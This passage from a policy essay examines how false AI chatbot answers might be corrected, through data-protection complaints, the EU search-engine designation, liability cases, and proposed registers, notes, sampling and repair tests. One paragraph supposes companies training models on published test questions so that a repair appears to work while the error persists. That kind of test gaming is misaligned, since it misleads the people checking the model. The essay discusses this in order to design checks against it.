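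OpenAI can argue that a language model only predicts likely words and doesn't keep a record of anyone's birthday. The law also judges accuracy in light of why an organization uses the data. In a preliminary joint report in May 2024, Europe's data protection regulators mostly rejected this kind of defence. They wrote that users are likely to take ChatGPT's answers as factually accurate, and that warning them about errors isn't enough to satisfy the accuracy rule. The report didn't decide any individual complaint.

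Noyb's second complaint, filed in Norway in March 2025, was far more serious. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely replied that he had murdered two of his sons and tried to kill the third, while correctly giving his home town and the number and sex of his children. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT was searching the web for information about people and no longer repeated the story. Noyb argued that the model could still contain the false data, and asked the regulator to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the data.

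The Austrian complaint went to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European office. The Irish regulator received it in September 2024 and was still working on it in March 2025. To keep the Norwegian complaint from being sent to Ireland too, noyb directed it at OpenAI's American company. Neither complaint seems to have produced a published decision. The man with the wrong birthday has waited more than two and a half years for a result, although the right he invoked should normally get him an answer within a month.

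The right also covers only the personal data of living people. The Munich publisher couldn't use it because companies aren't covered, and a historian who finds a wrong birth date for Kant can't use it either.

### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. OpenAI had reported about 120 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025. The extra duties begin four months after OpenAI receives the decision, so they should apply from around the end of December.

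OpenAI will then have to assess at least once a year how its service could contribute to *systemic risks*, for example to elections, public health or fundamental rights, and take reasonable measures against them. An outside auditor must examine this work every year. OpenAI must also give approved researchers access to data to study these risks. The Commission can impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

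The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets users search, in principle, all websites and returns results in any format. That describes ChatGPT when it looks something up on the web. The definition fits poorly when the model answers from memory or rewrites a letter, so the new duties may not cover those uses. Users often can't tell in advance which kind of answer they will get. The duties also may not cover errors like the one in the Holmen case, where the old model invented the murders without searching.

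The designation doesn't give users a right to have a false answer corrected. OpenAI has to manage risks across the whole service, and it could do this well without correcting a particular error. Thousands of wrong answers about medicines might be a public health risk, but one wrong date for a battle would not. The DSA's rules on reporting content, giving reasons and hearing appeals apply mainly to companies that host what users post. Even for those companies, the rules cover content that breaks the law or the company's terms, not content that is merely false.

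The status does little for an individual complaint. The Commission gave Google Search the same status in April 2023, but the Munich publisher still needed a lawyer and had to go to court.

Researchers may gain more from the designation than people who complain do. If they can connect their request to a systemic risk, they could use the DSA to get data that outside tests can't provide, such as how many people saw an error. The Commission has already enforced the duty to give researchers access, fining X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing their access to public data.

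OpenAI might argue that the designation entitles it to the protection that courts have given ordinary search engines. The Munich court would probably have rejected this argument, since Google Search had the same designation and the court still held Google responsible for its overview.

### Readers whom nobody defamed

The publisher, Walters and Holmen could all complain because the false statements were about them. Most wrong answers are about topics such as medicines, battles or yams, and they harm the reader.

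Courts have long been reluctant to let readers sue over wrong information. Two people needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to choose wild mushrooms to eat. A US federal appeals court ruled in 1991 that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. The judges distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them much like a compass. The distinction could matter to navigation apps, and perhaps to the Paxson family's suit over the collapsed bridge.

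The EU's highest court came to a similar conclusion in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had mistakenly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The court held that the newspaper wasn't a defective product just because its advice was wrong.

Readers do better when a business gives them wrong information about its own services. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could book at the normal price and claim a discount afterwards. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him, according to Kanzlei Dr. Bahr's *Zivilgericht British-Columbia*. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) compares this with the Hamm ruling and finds signs that judges will treat a company's chatbot like any other text on its website.

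A consumer organization, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, brought and won the Hamm case without having to find a patient whom the chatbot had misled. German law lets registered consumer organizations sue businesses over misleading advertising, so they can challenge an error even when the readers it misled never notice it. But the clinic was promoting its own doctors, and such suits don't cover errors outside advertising, such as a chatbot giving the wrong date for a battle.

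A reader who is physically injured has a better chance of making someone answer for an error than one who is only misinformed. A Florida pastor is suing OpenAI in California, alleging that inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). He will have to show that the advice caused the delay and that OpenAI, unlike the publisher of the mushroom book, owed him a duty of care.

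In the EU, new product liability rules apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. They explicitly treat software, including AI systems, as a product, so an injured person won't have to prove that the maker was careless. It is still unclear whether a wrong answer makes a chatbot defective, because the rules don't treat information itself as a product. They cover death, injury and damage to property or data, but not the harm of believing something false.

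A patient who reads the wrong normal range for a liver test, notices the mistake before it causes harm and reports it to Google has no injury to sue over and no personal data to correct. The Munich court noted that the EU's AI Act only allows people to complain to a market surveillance authority.

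## Which correction mechanisms could work for AI answers?

Most people who get a wrong AI answer have no legal way to have it corrected, so any general remedy would have to come from how companies design their products and from outside checks. Wikipedia, OpenStreetMap and Community Notes have mechanisms to borrow, but these depend on conditions that a private chatbot answer mostly doesn't meet.

### What the older systems depend on

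| Condition | In the older systems | In a private chatbot answer | Could design supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shared object to correct | Everyone sees the same article, map or post | Each user gets a separate text | Partly, by tracking claims that recur |
| Public visibility | Anyone can read the text and most complaints about it | Only the user and the company see it | Yes for claims, but not for whole conversations |
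| A history | Dated versions or public data show what changed | At most, the company has a private log | Yes, by saving dated answers to fixed questions |
| Outside power | Volunteers can edit the text or add a note | Users can only complain | Yes, if the company agrees |
| Varied checkers | Locals, specialists and opponents see the same text | One person sees it, usually someone who didn't know the answer | Partly, by sending recurring claims to people who know the subject |

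Most of the other problems arise because there is no shared answer to keep a history of, attach complaints to or check as a group. AI Overviews come closer to meeting the conditions because many people search for the same thing, and Grokipedia meets most of them.

The lack of an outside record can hurt a single user too. Menczer and his co-authors describe a 60-year-old man who consulted ChatGPT about cutting chloride out of his diet and then replaced his table salt with sodium bromide. He was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations caused by bromide poisoning. His doctors couldn't retrieve the conversation, so they never learned exactly what ChatGPT had told him. The paper proposes giving people a right of access to their own health conversations with AI systems. That would give a patient and their doctor a record of the conversation, but it wouldn't help anyone else who received the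 same advice.

Outside power is technically the easiest condition to meet, because a company that can put links under an answer can also put a correction there. But it would have to display text it hadn't chosen, as X does with Community Notes.

### A register of disputed claims

A public register could list disputed claims instead of disputed answers. An entry might record that a certain normal range for liver tests applies only to adult men. It would include the evidence, the products and model versions that got this wrong, the date of the first report and the company's response. Anyone who received the same claim in different words could add a report to the same entry.

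Indian fact-checkers have used a similar method for private messages since 2019. Outsiders can't read WhatsApp messages, so the fact-checkers see only what people choose to forward to their *tiplines*, phone numbers for reporting suspicious messages. If someone has already checked the claim in a message, the person who forwarded it gets the result immediately (*WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections*, 2025).

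This works well only if the same claims keep coming up. *Tiplines to Combat Misinformation on Encrypted Platforms* (2021) grouped messages sent to a tipline during India's 2019 election and compared them with messages from public WhatsApp groups. Of 257 relevant clusters, 93% matched at least one public message. But the researchers labelled only clusters with at least five different messages, so the comparison leaves out rarer claims. AI answers may also be less repetitive than forwarded messages, because a chatbot writes each one anew.

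A register of this kind could start without help from AI companies. Users would paste in an answer to see whether anyone had disputed its claims, but this would help only people who already had doubts. AI companies would have to check each answer against the register before showing it to reach everyone else.

False matches would then be a serious problem. If a billion answers a day contained 13 claims each, about the average for AI Overviews, software would have to check 13 billion claims. Even with one false match per million claims, it would attach 13,000 irrelevant corrections a day. Whether a claim is true can also depend on the date. "Francis is the current pope" was true for twelve years, so an entry has to include when and where a claim is wrong.

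Grouping reports could also help the company find the cause of an error. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examined a public register of the algorithms a municipality uses. The documents showed that nobody tracked error metrics for one system. The study warns that staff might therefore handle complaints one at a time and never see the systematic error behind them.

Menczer and his co-authors want companies to report harmful health conversations much as the drug industry reports side effects. Reports about a drug accumulate until they reveal a pattern that no single doctor could have seen. The researchers acknowledge that a patient wrongly told that a symptom is harmless may never connect a late diagnosis with the chatbot. That error would be missing from a register of such reports unless somebody else recognized it.

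### Notes on claims that recur

*Beyond Community Notes* (2025) reviews systems that display crowdsourced context alongside social media posts. For AI answers, a note could belong to a claim's entry in the register, and the company would show it under every answer that made the claim. One note on the liver ranges could then appear under answers to the abbreviated searches that got around Google's removal. Raters would use bridging to decide which notes appear.

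Bridging would have the same weaknesses for AI answers as it has on X, where raters have approved some mistaken health notes and often deadlock on political ones. Notes would therefore work best for claims that a layperson can check against a good source and that don't divide people politically. Many errors are in claims of this kind, such as the date of a battle.

Speed is a harder problem for AI answers than for posts on X. A post can circulate for days, but most people probably read a chatbot's answer within a minute or two. A note that takes 14 hours to appear helps only the people who ask later, unless the company also notifies those who asked earlier.

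Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes "community notes for everything", a layer of short corrections across the whole internet. AI would write the notes and predict which ones a broad range of readers would find helpful, so that a note could appear before many people had rated it. Readers' reactions would show whether the predictions were right. Forethought estimates very roughly that covering a tweet-length text would cost 1 to 10 cents. That is trivial for a post with thousands of readers, but a chatbot answer usually has only one reader. At that rate, covering a billion separate answers a day would cost $10 million to $100 million daily. Forethought expects the main obstacles to be getting people to use such a system and to trust it for the right reasons.

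### Eighteen thousand times too many ratings

The same difference between posts and answers makes it impossible for volunteers to rate corrections one answer at a time. The R Street Institute's data contain 35,521,327 ratings from September 2025 to 23 March 2026, or roughly 170,000 a day. Assume that people receive a billion AI answers a day, that users dispute 1% of them, and that each correction takes 304 ratings, as AI-written notes on X did:

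$$1{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 304 \approx 3 \text{ billion ratings a day}$$

That is about 18,000 times as many ratings as X's volunteers provide. At the R Street Institute's estimate of 1.5 minutes per rating, they would take 76 million hours a day, or 9.5 million people working eight hours each.

A billion answers is a cautious assumption. ChatGPT users alone sent about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, which summarizes a study by Harvard, Duke and OpenAI. OpenAI confirmed this total (BGR's *ChatGPT Gets Over 2.5 Billion Prompts Every Day*). It is probably higher now, because ChatGPT had just over 700 million weekly users then and has since passed a billion active users (BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). If each of the 2.5 billion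 messages got one answer, the same calculation would give about 45,000 times X's capacity. But many of those messages asked for help with writing or other tasks, so fewer than 2.5 billion answers would have contained facts to dispute.

Grouping disputed answers by claim reduces the work only for claims that recur. Suppose half of the 10 million disputed answers contain claims that each come up 1,000 times a day, and the other half contain claims that come up once. Suppose also that a tenth of the recurring claims are new each day and the rest already have notes.

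| What raters cover | Corrections per day | Ratings per day | Compared with X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every disputed answer separately | 10,000,000 | 3.04 billion | 18,000 times |
| Every disputed claim, grouped | 5,005,000 | 1.52 billion | 9,000 times |
| Recurring claims only | 5,000 | 1.52 million | 9 times |
| New recurring claims only | 500 | 152,000 | 0.9 times |

Grouping alone only halves the total, because each one-off claim still needs its own correction. Leaving the one-off claims uncorrected reduces the work to nine times X's capacity, and also reusing old notes brings it just within that capacity. Notes would then cover half of the disputed answers. The assumptions about how often claims recur are invented, and only the companies have the data to replace them. The 1% also covers only answers that users dispute, so it leaves out the errors they don't notice.

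AI could take over some of the rating. *Scaling human judgment in Community Notes* (2025) proposes that AI and people both write notes while people alone decide which ones appear, which is how X now works. The R Street Institute would also add AI raters, trained on the ratings of people with different political views. Their ratings would be labeled and count for less than human ones. This would make a first pass through the queue much faster. But if similar models produce the answer, the correction and the rating, all three could contain the same mistake. The R Street Institute warns that without human oversight, biases in AI raters could compound.

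### Checking a random sample

The nearest equivalent of Wikipedia's patrol would be an independent group that checks a random sample of real AI answers every day. A daily sample of 10,000 would be enough to measure a 10% error rate to within about 0.6 percentage points, whether the company gives a million answers a day or a billion.

A sample can also find particular errors. If a false claim appears in a share $q$ of all answers and the group checks $n$ answers a day, the number of days needed for a 95% chance of seeing it is about

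$$d \approx \frac{3}{nq}$$

Sampling would find a claim that appears in 100,000 of a billion daily answers within about 3 days. It would take about 300 days to find one that appears in 1,000, and it might never find the advice to plant yams too deep. Sampling therefore tends to find the most widely seen errors first. The group could check extra answers on medicines, where errors are more dangerous, or in small languages, where users have fewer alternatives.

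The checkers would also have to recognize the error, which takes time. If a professional spent an hour on each answer, at the $55 an hour that the R Street Institute uses for professional editing, checking 10,000 answers a day would cost about $200 million a year. Checking 10,000 a week would cost a seventh as much but find errors a seventh as fast. AI would probably check the answers first and leave people to examine the doubtful ones.

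For each error found, the company could search its logs for the false claim's first appearance and later publish the date when the claim became rare, for example when it appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 answers to the relevant questions. The time between the two dates would be the error's correction latency. The published figures should include errors that haven't been fixed, for the same reason that studies of Wikipedia have to.

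The main requirement is that someone outside the company draws the sample. Menczer and his co-authors write that a company reporting on itself chooses which harms to report, and they don't expect it to report problems against its own interest. They want independent researchers to have continuing access to the systems people really use, in every language. They write that compliance has fallen well short of EU law, which already requires very large platforms to provide some access of this kind.

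### When a source changes

AI companies could receive an alert when a publisher corrects or retracts a page that their answers cite. RetractionBot provides such alerts for Wikipedia, but an editor still has to fix the text. An AI search product could automate more of the correction by discarding the old page and writing the next answer from the new one. This would require companies to record which version of each page they used, and publishers to announce corrections in a form that software can read.

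Automatic alerts are most useful where few people are paying attention. Shi and colleagues found that Wikipedia editors corrected citations of retracted papers faster when the papers had attracted more attention on Twitter beforehand, though this association weakened over time. An alert works equally well for a paper that nobody has discussed.

Alerts wouldn't remove what a model learned from a retracted paper during training, because companies can't easily trace an answer back to a particular document. A company could instead give the model the retraction notice along with any question that touches on the paper. Supplying new facts this way worked better than editing the model. Many publishers also change pages without announcing it, and software that treated every such change as a correction would send many alerts about spelling and layout.

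Many chatbot users have accounts with saved conversations, so a company could put a warning on an answer it gave two months ago, which a publisher can't do with a printed book it has already sold. This seems well worth doing for a withdrawn claim about a drug dose, but most people would find a warning about the date of a battle annoying.

### Testing whether a repair lasts

Every entry in the register could have its own set of test questions, covering many wordings and related facts. Testers would ask them before and after the repair, and again whenever the company released a new model.

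This would be cheap compared with human checking. Testing 5,000 claims with 300 questions each would produce 1.5 million answers. If checking an answer costs 1 to 10 cents, as in Forethought's estimate for a short text, a full round would cost $15,000 to $150,000. The testers would also need permission to send that many automated questions, and would need to be told when a model changes.

A single reappearance of a claim shouldn't count as a failed repair. If the claim still appears in only 0.1% of answers, a test of 300 questions has about a 26% chance of finding it at least once. The register should therefore publish the rate before and after the repair instead of marking a claim "fixed" or "not fixed".

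Companies could train their models on the published questions and leave the error in place for other wordings. To detect this, testers could keep half the questions secret and replace them regularly. If a model did much better on the published half, the repair would probably be too narrow. Forethought similarly suggests varying the methods in its proposed tests of AI honesty and precision, so that companies can't simply aim for a high score. Even a good test covers only the questions the testers thought of, so it can't replace a sample of real answers.

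### Complaints that nobody settles

All of these mechanisms could leave a correct complaint unanswered. An independent body could take complaints that a company had rejected, or had ignored for, say, 30 days. The body would publish its decision with reasons, but to make the company accountable it would also need some power, such as requiring a note under the answer or imposing a penalty.

The number of cases could be manageable. If 1% of the 500 new recurring claims a day ended in a dispute, the body would receive about five cases a day, slightly more than OpenStreetMap's Data Working Group handled in 2018. But these cases would be harder to decide. For example, judging whether dietary advice for cancer patients is wrong requires clinicians, who sometimes disagree.

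People also have to believe that complaining is worth the effort. In the study of the municipal register, a member of a civil society organization couldn't tell how the city would handle a complaint and doubted that filing one was an efficient way to get redress. Publishing deadlines and past decisions would help.

Meta's Oversight Board is a partial model for correcting AI answers. The EU's Digital Services Act also lets users take disputes with online platforms to certified bodies outside the courts, though their decisions aren't binding. The R Street Institute opposes bringing EU-style content rules to the United States. It argues that government-directed fact-checking would create a permanent channel for official pressure on private speech, even if the fact-checkers were right.

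That is a good reason to keep such a body independent of the government, especially on political claims. The companies could set it up by contract and agree in advance to follow its decisions. But a company that joins voluntarily can usually leave, and one that pays the whole budget has influence over the body. Shared funding from several companies, with fixed terms and a published notice period for leaving, would reduce both problems but not remove them.

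### Objections to a public channel

People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and marriages, so it would be unacceptable for a public channel to publish whole conversations. A register needs only the claim, and users could choose which sentence to submit, as they do with WhatsApp tiplines. Some sentences still identify people, such as a claim about a rare disease at a named clinic. The operator could hold back a claim until 20 unconnected users had reported it, and never publish accusations against private individuals. The threshold would protect privacy but hide rare errors. Random samples carry more risk because the users didn't choose to submit anything, so access to them would need strict limits. Menczer and his co-authors agree that any transparency rule must specify who gets access to health data and under what protections.

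Manipulators would also use the channel. *Man Posing As San Francisco 49er Charged* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Oregon, 2026) describes an Oregon man accused of posing as an NFL player to women he met through dating apps, while his partner allegedly pretended to be his financial adviser. Both are charged with wire fraud and conspiracy over a scheme that allegedly began in February 2022. Investigators have identified 26 victims, and both men are presumed innocent.

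According to the court document that Harrison Dupré quotes, some of the women became suspicious and looked the man up online, but his false social media posts sometimes led search engines and AI to identify him as a San Francisco 49ers player. He had also reportedly shared screenshots of an AI Overview that named him as a wide receiver for the team. A few social media accounts were enough to make the women's searches support his story, and no technical attack seems to have been necessary.

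If a correction channel accepted reports without checking them, he could have reported an "error" when an AI system correctly answered that he wasn't on the team, and cited his own posts as evidence. The register should therefore require a source independent of the person who benefits, such as the team's roster, and a report alone shouldn't change an answer. Companies also shouldn't display a "disputed" label just because many people complain, or any organized group could attach one to a true statement. Still, with a public register, the first woman who discovered the lie could have warned the next one who searched for his name, although the rule against publishing accusations would have limited her to correcting the claim about the team.

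Another objection is that volunteers would be working unpaid for some of the world's richest companies. Wikipedia's volunteers already do this indirectly, since AI companies use their articles. Many people would reasonably refuse to do it directly. If anyone could reuse the register for free, the volunteers' work would at least benefit rival products and the public too. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) recommends reminding users that their feedback helps improve AI. People would have more reason to believe this if they could see what happened to their reports.

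Companies could also pay raters. At the R Street Institute's figures of 1.5 minutes per rating and $15 an hour, 304 ratings cost $114. Correcting 500 claims a day would cost about $21 million a year, which the largest AI companies could easily afford. But payment attracts people who rate carelessly or cheat, and the R Street Institute considers material rewards the most open to gaming. It suggests starting with recognition, such as badges for accuracy, and then giving reliable raters access to extra features. Another option is to pay randomly chosen people to rate claims assigned to them, somewhat like a jury. An organized group would find this system harder to take over.

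Company lawyers might object to a public log because plaintiffs would use its dated reports in court to show that a company knew about an error. But private reports can end up in court too, as the emails about the Hickory bridge did. A public log mainly makes such evidence easier to find, and it can also show that a company responded promptly. American federal courts generally don't allow a later repair as proof of earlier negligence, which removes one reason for delaying repairs. They can still admit the complaint itself, so companies still face some risk. Whoever runs the register could also face lawsuits. Forethought raises this problem for a tool that would rate how reliable public figures are, and suggests using a transparent method and stating clearly that the tool only reports its results.

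Finally, a company may be able to repair errors faster in private. Engineers who notice that a chatbot is recommending a dangerous dose should fix it immediately, without waiting for raters or a public discussion. Training can also improve millions of answers that nobody has reported. In both cases, the company could make the repair first and publish the entry the same day. Private handling can also be slow, as the Hickory bridge and the liver overviews showed. Those cases became public because something went wrong, so they may have been unusually slow. The companies could show what is typical by publishing their correction times for ordinary errors, including those they haven't fixed yet.
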